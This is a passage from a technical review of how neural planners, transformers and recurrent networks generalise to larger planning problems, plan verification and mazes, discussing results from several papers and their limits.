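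The network that Gupta and colleagues train receives a state and a goal but no action, so it can't learn what each action does. It learns which state a good planner would go to next. They argue that their model does well because it learns the "domain physics" instead of action sequences, but the physics is in the program that lists the legal successors. SymT has access to the same rules under regrounding. To find out whether predicting states is better than predicting actions or distances, someone would have to train all three kinds of model on the same graph features.

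The two papers also set different limits on plan length. SymT stops after 500 tokens, or 166 moves in Visitall, and a grid of 121 cells needs at least 120 moves. Gupta and colleagues allow ten steps per object, or 1,210 moves on that grid. Their model can make many more unnecessary moves than SymT and still succeed, which may explain part of the gap between 1.00 and 0.64.

The LSTMs have 1.2 to 2.1 million parameters. Gupta and colleagues estimate that SymT has 25 to 35 million and conclude that their model is about 30 times smaller. Fritzsche and colleagues themselves report 16 million for the plan writer, which makes the LSTMs 8 to 14 times smaller.

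### Why Logistics defeats all of them

None of these models solved any of the larger Logistics problems. Fritzsche and colleagues note that a simple method that delivers one package at a time always finds a plan quickly, though usually not the shortest. But delivering a package to another city can take 12 actions. A truck fetches it and takes it to the airport, an airplane collects it and flies it over, and a second truck takes it to its destination. The right action for a package also depends on whether its destination is in the same city.

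Fritzsche and colleagues connect the failure to a known limit of graph neural networks, which can't distinguish two graphs that Weisfeiler-Leman colouring gives the same colours. A small Logistics example shows how this can happen. City 1 has an airport x1 and an office y1, and city 2 has an airport x2 and an office y2. Each airport has a truck and an airplane.

| | Package 1 | Package 2 | Best first action for package 1 |
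|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | from x1 to y1 | from x2 to y2 | load it into the truck |
| Problem B | from x1 to y2 | from x2 to y1 | load it into the airplane |

In problem A, the links form two short loops, one of which runs from package 1 through x1, city 1 and y1 back to package 1. In problem B, they form one long loop, from package 1 through x1, city 1, y1, package 2, x2, city 2 and y2 back to package 1. But each package, airport, city and office has the same kinds of neighbours in both problems, so the colouring gives identical counts after any number of rounds. A model that bases its choice on these counts must choose the same kind of action in both problems.

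Two rounds of colouring also cannot capture much simpler relationships, because a node's colour then depends only on nodes up to two links away. A package is connected to its location through a fact, so the location is two links away and the city is four. No colour can therefore record that a package is in the same city as its destination, even in problems without any such symmetry.

This limit can't be the full explanation. The LSTM solved 85% of the Logistics interpolation problems, so the counts contain enough information for most problems with two or four goals. With six goals, just one more than in training, its score fell to 0.25. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the dependencies between trucks, airplanes and packages, which matching one step at a time doesn't preserve. Unseen colours may also contribute, for example at an airport where many packages wait.

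The limit also doesn't apply directly to the transformers that write plans, because they receive object names and could in principle detect when the same city name occurs in two facts. They did poorly even on interpolation. SymT's best interpolation score in Logistics was only 0.26 and PlanGPT's was 0.44, so neither had properly learned the domain. Delivering one package at a time would reach the 500-token cap after about nine long deliveries, so the cap doesn't explain the failures on problems with seven or eight goals.

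Gupta and colleagues include a classical planner, Fast Downward, which solved 26% of the larger Logistics problems within 60 seconds each. They had it search for shortest plans, which is much harder than finding any plan, so it is a weak baseline for the learned models.

### Relational networks before and since

Relational networks for planning are older than these transformers. Gupta and colleagues trace them back to Action Schema Networks, or ASNets, which Sam Toyer and colleagues introduced in 2018. An ASNet has a small module for each possible action and each possible fact, and connects each action to the facts that it uses or changes in its STRIPS description. For example, the module for stack(a, b) is connected to those for holding(a) and clear(b). All stack modules share the same weights, so a problem with more blocks needs more copies of the module but no new parameters. The designers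 thus build the action descriptions into the network's connections, and training only has to determine which actions are useful.

SymNet, the graph-based system of Garg and colleagues, works on problems where actions have uncertain effects. It computes a vector for each node from the nodes around it, and scores an action using the vectors of the objects involved. Both networks have a fixed number of layers, so information can travel only a fixed distance through the problem. A fact at the bottom of a very tall tower, or at the far end of a long chain of deliveries, may be too far away to affect the choice of action.

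More recent learned planners do much better in some domains. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) reports 83% coverage on 90 Blocksworld problems for a planner that follows its learned policy without search, with plans averaging about 410 actions. The same method solves 92% of the problems in Ferry, a simple transport domain, but only 26% in Rovers and 19% in Floortile. So learned planners can exceed the 0.50 that Gupta and colleagues report in Blocksworld, but success in one domain is still weak evidence of success in another.

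### A transformer with an external memory

In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) supply knowledge through the training data instead of the decoding program. In their chain of computation design, a small transformer runs in a loop and stores its work in an external memory. On each pass, it reads one block of memory, which contains one instruction and everything needed to carry it out. It then writes any actions for the plan, any new instructions, and a pointer to the next block to read. Its input stays about the same length however long the plan becomes.

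In Blocksworld, the transformer learns a fixed procedure of putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers. The training data list this procedure one instruction at a time, including the state after each move. No program supplies the STRIPS actions at test time, so the network, unlike the models with regrounding or successor lists, has to work out the effects of the actions itself. Futuhi and Sturtevant report success rates above 99% on new problems, but they trained on examples of every size they tested, so the result measures interpolation.

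They explain the benefit of short inputs with a bound on errors. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step and c the largest chance of recovering from one. In a very long plan, the probability of being wrong is then at least

$$1 - \frac{c}{c+\epsilon} = \frac{\epsilon}{c+\epsilon}.$$

With ε = 0.1% and c = 1%, this bound is about 9%. If the transformer instead rereads its whole history, in their analysis irrelevant text accumulates until each prediction is no better than a random guess, and the same c gives a bound near 99%. Keeping the input short prevents this accumulation, but a network that makes any errors can still fail on long plans.

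Futuhi and Sturtevant's experiment with the Tower of Hanoi shows a different limit. They held out some of the instructions during training and tested the model on puzzles with 1 to 15 disks. It solved 92%, and most of its failures came from arithmetic with numbers that were not in its training data. A puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, so the pointers can become very large. When they handled the arithmetic separately, the failures disappeared. They also replaced the pointers with a stack, where the network can only add or remove the top instruction, and the system then solved puzzles with up to 20 disks.

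A block number that never occurred in training would probably cause similar trouble in Blocksworld, because the network would have no trained vector for it. SymT's random renaming is one way to avoid this. No Blocksworld training problem has more than seven blocks, but over many examples the program assigns all 123 names, so every name gets some training. The vocabulary still limits SymT to problems with at most 123 objects.

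## Why transformers can check some long plans and not others

The models that wrote plans in Blocksworld and Logistics failed on larger problems, but their scores don't show which part of the task caused the failures. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) study plan verification, a simpler task for which they can prove results. A transformer reads an initial state, a plan and a goal, and answers whether the plan is valid, meaning that every action is legal when it is taken and the goal holds at the end. The transformer isn't given the actions' preconditions and effects, so it has to learn them from plans labelled correct or incorrect.

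Sarrof and colleagues ask whether a transformer trained on short plans can learn to check long ones. They find that the answer depends on what the actions in the domain can do, and distinguish four classes:

- In a **delete-free** domain, actions only add facts.
- In a **well-formed** domain, every effect that an action lists changes something. An action never adds a fact that is already true or deletes one that is already false.
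- In an ordinary **STRIPS** domain, an action can also list effects that change nothing, such as opening a door that is already open.
- In a domain with **conditional effects**, the result of an action can depend on the state. For example, picking up a ball may drain a robot's battery only if the ball is heavy.

Blocksworld is well-formed. For example, the three facts that stack(x, y) adds are all false while the hand holds x. Sarrof and colleagues manually checked the ten domains in the 2023 planning competition's learning track and judged seven of them well-formed, given the problems that the organisers' generators produce. Satellite is an exception because a satellite can take the same image twice.

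### Checking a plan by counting

The theory uses C-RASP, a small programming language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024 to describe computations that transformers can do. At each position of a string, a C-RASP program can test which symbol is there, count the positions so far where some condition holds, add or subtract counts, and compare two counts at that position. The version used here can also look back a fixed number of positions and tell, for example, odd positions from even ones.

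Transformers can count because attention can give every earlier position the same weight. If 3 of the 10 actions so far put a red ball into a bag and 2 took one out, equal weights give averages of 0.3 and 0.2. Both averages are counts divided by the same number, so comparing them also compares the counts.

In a well-formed domain, counting is enough to follow a fact p through a plan. Let $I_p$ be 1 if p is true at the start and 0 otherwise, and let $A_p(i)$ and $D_p(i)$ be the numbers of additions and deletions of p up to position i. The value of the fact is then

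$$v_p(i) = I_p + A_p(i) - D_p(i).$$

This value is always 0 or 1 in a valid plan, because p has to become false before an action can add it again. The rest of the check also needs only counts. For each action, the program tests the preconditions against the values just before it. At the end, the number of illegal actions must be zero and every fact in the goal must have the value 1. The test is simpler in a delete-free domain, where p is true if $I_p + A_p(i)$ is at least 1.

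### The last relevant action

Counting can fail when actions are allowed to change nothing. Colors, one of the domains that Sarrof and colleagues designed, has actions that add a colour to a bag or remove it. Suppose a bag starts empty:

| Actions on red, in order | Additions minus deletions | Red in the bag at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| add, remove, add | 1 | yes |
| add, add, remove | 1 | no |
| remove, remove, add | −1 | yes |

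All three rows are legal in the STRIPS version, but only the first is legal in the well-formed version. The first two rows have the same counts but different outcomes, so no rule based on these counts alone can get both right. The correct rule is that red is in the bag if the last action on red was "add". Looking back a fixed number of positions isn't enough to find that action, because any number of actions on other colours can come after the last one on red.

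The underlying task is called FlipFlop. In a string of the letters a, b and e, b switches something on, a switches it off and e does nothing. The string is valid if its last letter other than e is b. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) proves that no C-RASP program can recognise the valid strings. Part of the difficulty is that C-RASP can compare counts only at the same position. A program could check whether any a came after a certain b by comparing the number of a's up to that b with the number up to the end, but these two positions can be arbitrarily far apart.

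*Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?* (Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) says this result explains the persistent errors that earlier researchers found when they trained transformers on FlipFlop. The task is easy for recurrent networks because they can store one bit and overwrite it whenever an a or a b arrives.

A different form of attention would also help. Núñez-Molina and colleagues showed that transformers with hard attention, which selects a single position instead of averaging over many, can represent the check for STRIPS plans when the set of objects is fixed. Their result is about what such a network can represent, whereas Sarrof and colleagues study what a standard transformer will learn from short examples.

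### Parity and Lights Out

Conditional effects cause a different problem, which Sarrof and colleagues illustrate with the puzzle Lights Out. Pressing a light switches it and its neighbours from on to off or from off to on, and the goal is to turn all the lights off.

In a row of three lights, all initially off, pressing light 1 switches lights 1 and 2, and pressing light 2 switches all three. Pressing both changes only light 3. If a plan repeats this pair of presses, light 3 is on after one pair, off after two and on after three. If the goal requires light 3 to be off, the plan reaches it only if the number of pairs is even. Pressing the same light twice in a row changes nothing, so a plan can also include double presses that make it longer without affecting the result.

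Checking such a plan means deciding whether a string contains an even number of certain items, known as the parity problem. Huang and colleagues proved that C-RASP can't express it either. A C-RASP program can tell whether a position is odd or even, but this doesn't show whether the number of relevant items is even once other items come between them.

Sarrof and colleagues also wrote a well-formed version of the puzzle, with a separate action for each light and each combination of states that it and its neighbours can be in. A corner light has two neighbours, so it needs eight actions, and a 5 by 5 board needs 512. Each action has fixed additions and deletions, which a program can count. But the action's name also shows which of the affected lights were on before the press. Whoever writes the plan has to work this out, so the new version gives the transformer information it would otherwise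 have to calculate.

### From a counting program to longer inputs

Huang and colleagues prove that, under an idealised form of training, transformers generalise to longer inputs on any task that has a C-RASP program. For each length n, the procedure considers transformers that accept inputs of up to n symbols. From those that give the right answer on every input of length up to n/2, it picks one that is close to the simplest. The measure of complexity penalises depth, large weights and attention that depends on the positions of far-apart symbols. For such a task, whenever n exceeds some length $N_0$, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs of length up to n.

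The proof works by elimination. The limit on complexity leaves a finite number of possible algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input of finite length, so once the training data covers inputs long enough to expose all these failures, only correct algorithms remain.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on 17 sets of strings from an earlier benchmark. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of them and proved that none exists for the other four. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The transformers succeeded on the 13 sets and failed on the other four, while LSTMs had done well on all 17 in earlier work. The prediction of failure depends more on such experiments, because the theorem doesn't prove that training must fail at twice the length when no program exists.

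### When new objects appear

With a fixed set of objects, a C-RASP program can have a separate line for every action on every object. But a program written for red and blue balls has no line for a green ball, so it can't check a plan that involves one.

Sarrof and colleagues therefore extended the language to C*-RASP, which can test whether two object names are the same. To check whether a robot can pick up a ball in a room, a program searches the earlier text for a fact or action that involves the same ball and the same room. The program never needs to name a particular ball, so its rules are relational. The guarantee again assumes idealised training, which now also treats all names alike.

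| Class of domain | Fixed set of objects | Growing set of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Delete-free | extends to longer plans | extends to longer plans and more objects |
| Well-formed | extends to longer plans | extends to longer plans and more objects |
| STRIPS | some domains contain FlipFlop | some domains contain FlipFlop |
| Conditional effects | some domains contain parity | some domains contain parity |

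The negative results apply to some domains in a class, but not necessarily all. In Satellite, taking an image twice adds the same fact twice, but no action deletes it. A program could test whether at least one action has added that fact, as in a delete-free domain, and use other tests for other facts.

### The experiments

Sarrof and colleagues trained eight-layer GPT-2-style transformers on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Half of the plans in each set were valid, so guessing scores 50%. They used between 180,000 and 1.72 million training examples per domain and trained each model with four random seeds. They chose the best saved version of each model using separate plans of 101 to 200 actions, which favours versions that handle long plans well.

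In Colors and Heavy Grippers, a version of Gripper in which some balls are heavy, longer plans also have more objects. The well-formed versions of both domains and the delete-free version of Heavy Grippers stayed accurate on the longer plans. Accuracy in the STRIPS version of Colors fell as plans grew, although the networks had learned that version almost perfectly at the training lengths. (This leaves out one seed that never did well in training.)

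Further tests varied the number of objects and the length of the plan separately. The results for Colors were:

| Objects | Actions | Well-formed | STRIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 100 | 99.98% | 80.2% |
| 14 | 100 | 99.98% | 71.7% |
| 15 | 100 | 99.5% | 66.6% |
| 15 | 141–160 | 99.9% | 67.1% |
| 15 | 161–180 | 99.8% | 67.0% |
| 15 | 181–200 | 99.3% | 63.5% |

This is strong evidence for the theory because the two versions have the same objects, the same kinds of names and the same plan lengths, and differ only in whether an action's effect can already hold before the action. With 15 objects and 100 actions, that difference changes accuracy by 33 points.

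The STRIPS scores fall quickly as the number of objects grows, but hardly change when a plan with 15 objects grows from 100 actions to about 150. FlipFlop may explain this pattern too. In training, the number of colour-bag combinations was about a quarter of the plan length, so a 100-action plan had about 25 combinations, or 5 colours and 5 bags. With 7 colours and 8 bags, there are 56. If actions are random, the last action on a given combination is on average about as many steps back as there are combinations. Adding objects therefore increases the distance to the relevant action from about 25 steps to about 56, whereas adding actions mostly leaves it unchanged. Sarrof and colleagues don't report accuracy by distance, which would test this explanation directly.

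The tests of plan length also don't fully isolate length. Under the rule used to generate the training plans, 15 objects is well above the training range, so a plan with 15 objects and 200 actions differs from the training data in both number of objects and length. A test with 10 objects and 200 actions would show the effect of length alone.

Heavy Grippers has no version for which the theory predicts failure, so it tests only the positive prediction:

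| Objects | Actions | Well-formed | Delete-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81–100 | 100 | 100% | 99.5% |
| 101–120 | 100 | 100% | 98.2% |
| 121–140 | 100 | 100% | 96.2% |
| 140 | 140–159 | 100% | 100% |
| 140 | 160–179 | 100% | 98.3% |
| 140 | 180–199 | 98.1% | 90.1% |

The delete-free version loses almost 10 points on the longest plans, although its task has a C*-RASP program. The Heavy Grippers test is also easier than checking every step, because illegal actions appeared only as the last step of a plan.

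### Two problems with the Lights Out result

In Lights Out, the transformers scored at chance on the version with conditional effects and perfectly on the well-formed version. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than the Colors result.

With conditional effects, the transformers scored at chance even on plans of the training lengths. This result therefore does not test C-RASP, which predicts whether a transformer that has learned a task on short inputs will still do it on longer ones.

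A network could apparently classify every well-formed plan from its last action, without following the lights. Sarrof and colleagues made each invalid plan by replacing the last press of a valid plan with a different legal press that leaves at least one light on. In a valid plan, the last press turns off every light it affects, so it must have the name for "all of these lights are on". The replacement can never have such a name, because just before the last press only the correct light and its neighbours are on, and no other press affects only lights from this group. Sarrof and colleagues don't say whether their networks used this shortcut. Replacing an action in the middle of the plan and then renaming the later presses to match the new states would make the test harder, but the last action could still reveal the answer unless the invalid plans also ended with an "all on" press.

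### What a guarantee in the limit leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a sufficient training length $N_0$ exists, but Huang and colleagues give no practical bound on it, which a researcher with a particular network would need. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), later work showed that no algorithm can calculate such a bound for C-RASP programs in general. For a restricted version with finite precision, bounds exist but are exponential. The same paper obtains polynomial bounds by measuring the length of strings after compressing their repeated parts.

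Unlike the idealised procedure, ordinary training uses a sample of the possible inputs, doesn't always fit them perfectly, and doesn't search for the simplest network. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) describe the guarantee as applying to a sequence of transformers, trained on ever longer inputs or larger vocabularies, that converge on one algorithm. A single network trained on plans of up to 100 actions might not have reached that algorithm. The theory also covers only transformers with learned position vectors or no positional encoding, which excludes the rotary encodings that many current language models use. It assumes that the network answers without writing out intermediate steps.

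Being able to check plans also doesn't make a transformer able to find them. Blocksworld is well-formed, so the theory predicts that a transformer can learn to check long Blocksworld plans, yet the transformers that wrote plans solved few of the larger Blocksworld problems. A checker only has to follow the actions it is given, while a planner has to choose among many possible actions, and a bad choice may not become apparent until much later.

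The negative results also don't automatically apply to transformers that write only shortest plans. The proofs use plans that contain loops or actions with no effect, and a shortest plan contains neither. Such a transformer's plans may never contain the repeated additions that make STRIPS plans hard to check.

### Learning to search a graph

The idealised procedure fits every input up to a given length, so it can't show how the choice of training examples affects what a network learns. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect on a task close to route planning, in which a transformer receives a graph and classifies every pair of nodes by whether a path connects them.

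A simplified transformer with L layers can provably solve the task when the shortest path between any two connected nodes has at most $3^L$ links. Suppose each node's vector covers all nodes within distance d. If two nodes are at most 2d apart, their vectors overlap, and attention can add one vector to the other. The combined vector reaches nodes up to 3d away. The input covers distance 1, so one layer reaches distance 3 and two layers reach distance 9. Networks without negative weights provably can't exceed this limit.

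Ye and colleagues then trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but they got almost none completely right among graphs made of two separate 10-node chains. The longest path in each chain has nine links, so two layers should have been enough.

This happened because some of the training graphs had paths longer than nine links. The network couldn't trace these paths, but it could often guess correctly by predicting a connection between any two nodes that each had many links. This shortcut improved its training score and competed with the general method. When Ye and colleagues removed those graphs from the training data, networks of the same design learned to handle the two chains.

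More varied training data can rule out a wrong rule, as in the grid game, but here some of the variety made the network more likely to learn a wrong one. A simplified one-layer network, which can handle distances up to 3, did best when the training graphs included distances up to 3. With a maximum of 2, it didn't generalise to longer paths, and with a maximum of 4, it struggled to learn the general method. This suggests that the hardest planning problems in training should match what the network can compute, although none of these studies tested this on plans.

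The kind of graph mattered in other experiments too. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers reached near-perfect accuracy on grids but struggled on separate chains, even when they trained on chains. The paper suggests that grids are easier because a network can place their nodes in a low-dimensional space and read off the connections from their positions.

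Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found that small transformers can learn to search a graph given the right training data. Each layer extends the set of nodes the network has found to be reachable, much as in the account of Ye and colleagues. But learning became harder as the graphs grew, and neither more parameters nor writing out the search step by step solved the problem.

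The number of layers is a stricter limit here than in plan checking. A counting program of fixed size can check a well-formed plan of any length, but a path three times as long needs another layer. A network that can repeat the same layer as often as a problem requires would avoid this limit if it learned a step that still works after many repetitions.

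## Recurrent networks on larger mazes and puzzles

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained a network of this kind on small mazes and let it run for longer on larger ones. A later version solved most of a test set of mazes 22 times as wide as any in training, which makes these networks the strongest evidence that a model can extrapolate without symbols.

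### One block, repeated

The network takes as input an image of a maze with black walls, white corridors and coloured squares for the start and end. It outputs a second image that marks the path between them, and an answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right. The agent's position is the state, so the marked path amounts to a plan.

Each layer is convolutional, meaning it computes new numbers for a pixel from the current numbers at that pixel and its eight neighbours. It uses the same weights at every pixel, so it can process an image of any size. Four layers form a block. An ordinary convolutional network has a series of blocks with different weights, but this one applies a single block repeatedly. Users can therefore run it for more iterations after training without adding parameters.

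Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 squares and tested them on 10,000 mazes of 13 by 13. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes when they ran for 20 iterations, and over 70% when they ran for 25.

Larger mazes need more iterations because information moves only one pixel per layer. A simple method called dead-end filling shows how local steps can still solve a whole maze:

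1. Find every corridor square that has only one open neighbour and is neither the start nor the end.
2. Turn those squares into walls.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

If the maze has no loops, only the path from start to end remains. A side corridor of 5 squares disappears after 5 rounds, and one of 500 squares after 500 rounds. The rule is the same in both cases, but a network with a fixed number of layers could not run enough rounds to remove a sufficiently long corridor.

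### Keeping extra iterations from doing harm

The 2021 networks could lose a correct answer if they ran for too many iterations. In one example, the output matched the solution at iteration 7 but had wrong pixels again at iteration 9. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this "overthinking" and make two changes to prevent it.

The first change, recall, gives the block the original maze again at every iteration. If x is the maze and φ stands for the network's internal numbers, one iteration is

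$$\varphi_k = r(\varphi_{k-1}, x).$$

Without recall, the network receives the maze as input only once and has to preserve the position of every wall through all later iterations, so small errors can build up.

The second change is to the training. The training program runs the network for a random number of iterations n, then for k more, and penalises errors in the result. It adjusts the weights using only the last k iterations. The block therefore has to improve whatever partial solution it receives, and it can't learn behaviour that works only at, say, the fifth iteration. The full loss combines this "progressive" loss with the usual loss after 30 iterations:

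$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{30} + \alpha\,L_{\text{progressive}},$$

with α = 0.01 for mazes. In training, n + k is never more than 30.

All the networks in the next table trained on 9 by 9 mazes. The scores are the percentages of mazes solved at the best number of iterations:

| Design | 13 × 13 | 59 × 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Different weights in each block | 38.2 | 0 |
| One repeated block | 85.6 | 0 |
| Repeated block, progressive loss | 86.1 | 0 |
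| Repeated block, recall | 99.9 | 82.7 |
| Repeated block, recall and progressive loss | 99.9 | 97.3 |

(The averages leave out networks that stayed below 99% accuracy on the training mazes, which was one in five of those with recall.)

The plain repeated block looks fairly robust on 13 by 13 mazes but solves no 59 by 59 mazes. Another variant, whose loss penalised long running times, solved 93.8% of 33 by 33 mazes but also no 59 by 59 mazes. Performance on moderately larger mazes can therefore be a poor guide to performance on much larger ones.

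The best design solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201 by 201 squares, using 2,000 iterations. In 20 of the 26 failures, only one pixel was wrong. It also solved an 801 by 801 maze that Bansal and colleagues show as an example. (They give both 10,000 and 20,000 iterations for this maze, but their count of 100,004 layers fits only 20,000.)

In another test, they ran a network on one 13 by 13 maze for 50 iterations and then replaced its internal state with one from a different maze. Networks with recall and the progressive loss still solved the original maze every time, while networks without recall never did. The learned procedure apparently depends on the input maze and hardly at all on the internal state it starts from.

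The design also works on the parity problem, which has no C-RASP program. At every position in a string of bits, the network had to output whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. After training on 32-bit strings, networks with both changes got 97.1% of 512-bit strings completely right. Without recall, the best average was 11.3%.

### Loops and open starts

The training mazes also contained no loops, and the start was always at a dead end. The larger test mazes shared both properties. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested the trained network from Bansal and colleagues on mazes in which they varied these properties as well as the size.

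They first confirmed that the network, trained on 9 by 9 mazes, could solve larger ones. With 3,000 iterations, it solved all 100 test mazes at each size from 9 by 9 to 99 by 99. They then allowed the start to be anywhere in the maze, so that several corridors could lead away from it. Accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. The failure rate was about the same on larger mazes, and extra iterations didn't help.

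Knutson and colleagues created loops by opening each remaining wall between neighbouring cells with a small probability. Accuracy dropped rapidly as this probability rose, and running the network for more than 30 iterations made no difference. In its wrong answers, the network left the loops in the marked path. Dead-end filling also leaves loops in the path, because every square in a loop has at least two open neighbours and so never becomes a wall.

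They ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and numbers of loops, all starting at a dead end. The network's output matched the algorithm's in 98.8% of them, including many that both got wrong. Dead-end filling is correct for loop-free mazes of any size, which explains why the network generalised to larger mazes but not to mazes with loops. A shortest-path search would have given the same answers on every training maze, so this is another case of underspecification.

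The failures with open starts need another explanation, because dead-end filling would solve those mazes. In training, the only open square next to the start was always on the path, so the network never had to remove a side corridor that began there. It may have learned to keep whatever touches the start. Knutson and colleagues note that the mistakes are often in the start square or next to it, which fits this explanation. However, they didn't test the explanation, and they found no clear pattern in the failures overall.

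They also tested PI-Net, an earlier network that repeats its block until its internal values stop changing. Its accuracy fell only to 94% with open starts, but it did worse than the other network on mazes larger than 59 by 59. The two networks had trained on the same mazes but generalised differently.

Adding loops to the training mazes helped only partly. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9 by 9 mazes with different shares of the walls opened. Opening 1% of them greatly improved accuracy across the whole range of test mazes. A 9 by 9 maze has 16 walls that could open, so about 15% of the training mazes would contain a loop at that rate. But networks trained with loops extrapolated less well to larger mazes. This may be because choosing the shorter of two routes requires comparing distances, which can be longer in a large maze than in any training maze, whereas dead-end filling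 depends only on which squares are open.

### What the repeated block builds in

The design of these networks supplies a lot of structure, although it doesn't include a maze-solving rule. The image shows which squares are adjacent, the network applies one local rule at every square and every iteration, and recall keeps the problem available. The user can also run more iterations for a larger maze. Training only has to find the rule, and each training maze comes with its complete solution.

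The local rule, like a relational rule, applies to any number of squares. But the maze networks had to learn that walls block movement, whereas the NeSy-MM's designers supplied its movement rule.

The experiments suggest that sharing weights helps a little even without extra iterations. At the same depth of 44 layers, the 2021 networks with a repeated block solved 29.7% of 13 by 13 mazes, while ordinary networks solved 22.5%. Extra depth without sharing was not enough on the parity task, where ordinary networks with up to 528 layers never solved more than 53% of 40-bit strings, while networks with a repeated block exceeded 90%.

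A maze image shows every state at once, but most planning problems have too many states for that. Blocksworld with ten blocks has about 59 million arrangements, counting only those where the hand is empty. A network would instead have to apply a rule repeatedly to objects and facts, and the facts that matter for an action may not be close together.

Two recent designs, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model (both 2025), also apply small networks repeatedly. Their main maze benchmark uses hard 30 by 30 mazes for both training and testing, so it doesn't test extrapolation to larger mazes. *DART* (2026) does test larger problems, and it changes the training of recurrent networks but not their architecture. It identifies the large number of invalid solutions relative to valid ones as a key obstacle. In a maze without loops, for example, only one set of squares forms the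 correct path, while the number of wrong sets grows exponentially with the number of squares.

### Transformers that train on their own answers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) kept a standard six-layer transformer and changed its training data. They wrote each maze as a list of numbered places and the connections between them, with no loops. The transformer wrote the path as a series of places.

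The transformer first trains on 5 million solved mazes with 30 places and paths of up to 9 steps. A program then generates 50,000 mazes with 10-step paths, the transformer solves them, and its answers become new training data. The next round uses 11-step paths, and so on. Each round relies on the transformer solving problems slightly harder than those it has trained on.

Wrong answers also entered the training data, and without a filter they accumulated until the process collapsed. Lee and colleagues therefore trained three transformers with different random seeds and kept only the answers that all three agreed on. With this filter, they report success on paths of up to 30 steps.

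As the paths grew longer, the transformer had to write longer answers but had fewer wrong turns to avoid. A 9-step path visits 10 of the 30 places, which leaves 20 for wrong turns. A 25-step path leaves only 4, and a 29-step path leaves none. (Without loops, 30 places can't form a path of more than 29 steps, so the figure of 30 must be slightly off.) A second experiment kept the path at 9 steps and added three places per round, which did add wrong turns. The answers that passed the filter stayed above 99.7% correct.

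They also replaced the vote with a program that checks answers against the maze. Checking every move worked better than checking only whether the path ended in the right place. The vote did about as well as checking every move, so a symbolic checker was unnecessary here. Voting depends on the transformers making different mistakes, though. If they all learned the same wrong rule, they would give the same wrong answers.

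By the last round, the transformer has trained on mazes almost as hard as the test mazes. It has extrapolated by one step or three places at a time. It needs a supply of harder mazes sorted by difficulty, but not their correct answers. Bansal and colleagues' network trained only on 9 by 9 mazes, so its result is a stricter test of extrapolation.

*GenPlan* (2024) instead trains a sequence model for grid worlds to generate subgoals, such as fetching a key before opening a door, together with the states that lead to them. In the BabyAI tasks, removing parts of this training made agents fail to collect keys or open doors in the right order. Subgoals break a long plan into shorter pieces, but testing on new room layouts of a familiar size would still measure only interpolation.

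### Four puzzles with adjustable size

Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark called RecurrReason in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*. "Recurrent" refers to the puzzles, and the models are ordinary transformers, T5 (60 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). Each model takes the current state and the goal as input and outputs the next state, which becomes its next input. No program supplies the rules or corrects the states.

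The size N is the number of blocks in Blocksworld or disks in the Tower of Hanoi. In Checkers Jumping, N red and N blue pieces swap sides along a row. In River Crossing, N actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is present. Training used sizes 1 to 7. The best scores were:

| Puzzle | Shortest solution | New puzzles, N = 1–7 | N = 8–10 |
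|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | grows roughly with N | 97.3% | 81.0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 moves | 11.1% | 0% |
| Checkers Jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 moves | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| River Crossing | depends on N and the boat | 0% | 0% |

Only the Blocksworld results are informative about extrapolation, because the models had not learned the other three puzzles even at familiar sizes. The 11.1% on Tower of Hanoi is one solved puzzle out of nine, and that puzzle had a single disk. The Checkers Jumping puzzles that were solved started in the goal state.

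The Blocksworld result comes from a T5 model pretrained on ordinary text. It solved 84% of puzzles with eight or nine blocks and 75% with ten. But these puzzles don't need longer plans than the training puzzles. The average shortest solution has 9.1 moves with seven blocks, 9.2 with eight, 8.6 with nine and 8.4 with ten. The benchmark includes only puzzles that a search program solved within a set limit, which may have excluded the harder large ones. The result is good evidence that the model extrapolates to more blocks, but not to longer plans.

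GPT-2 solved 24.6% of the Blocksworld puzzles at the sizes used in training and none of the larger ones. Mannem and colleagues attribute this to the order of its input. The state comes before the goal, and GPT-2 processes each word using only earlier words, so its encoding of the state can't take the goal into account. T5 processes the state and goal together. Mannem and colleagues could have tested this explanation by putting the goal first, but they don't report doing so.

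They also argue that small errors become fatal in long solutions. If each move is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of completing L moves is

$$(1-\epsilon)^L.$$

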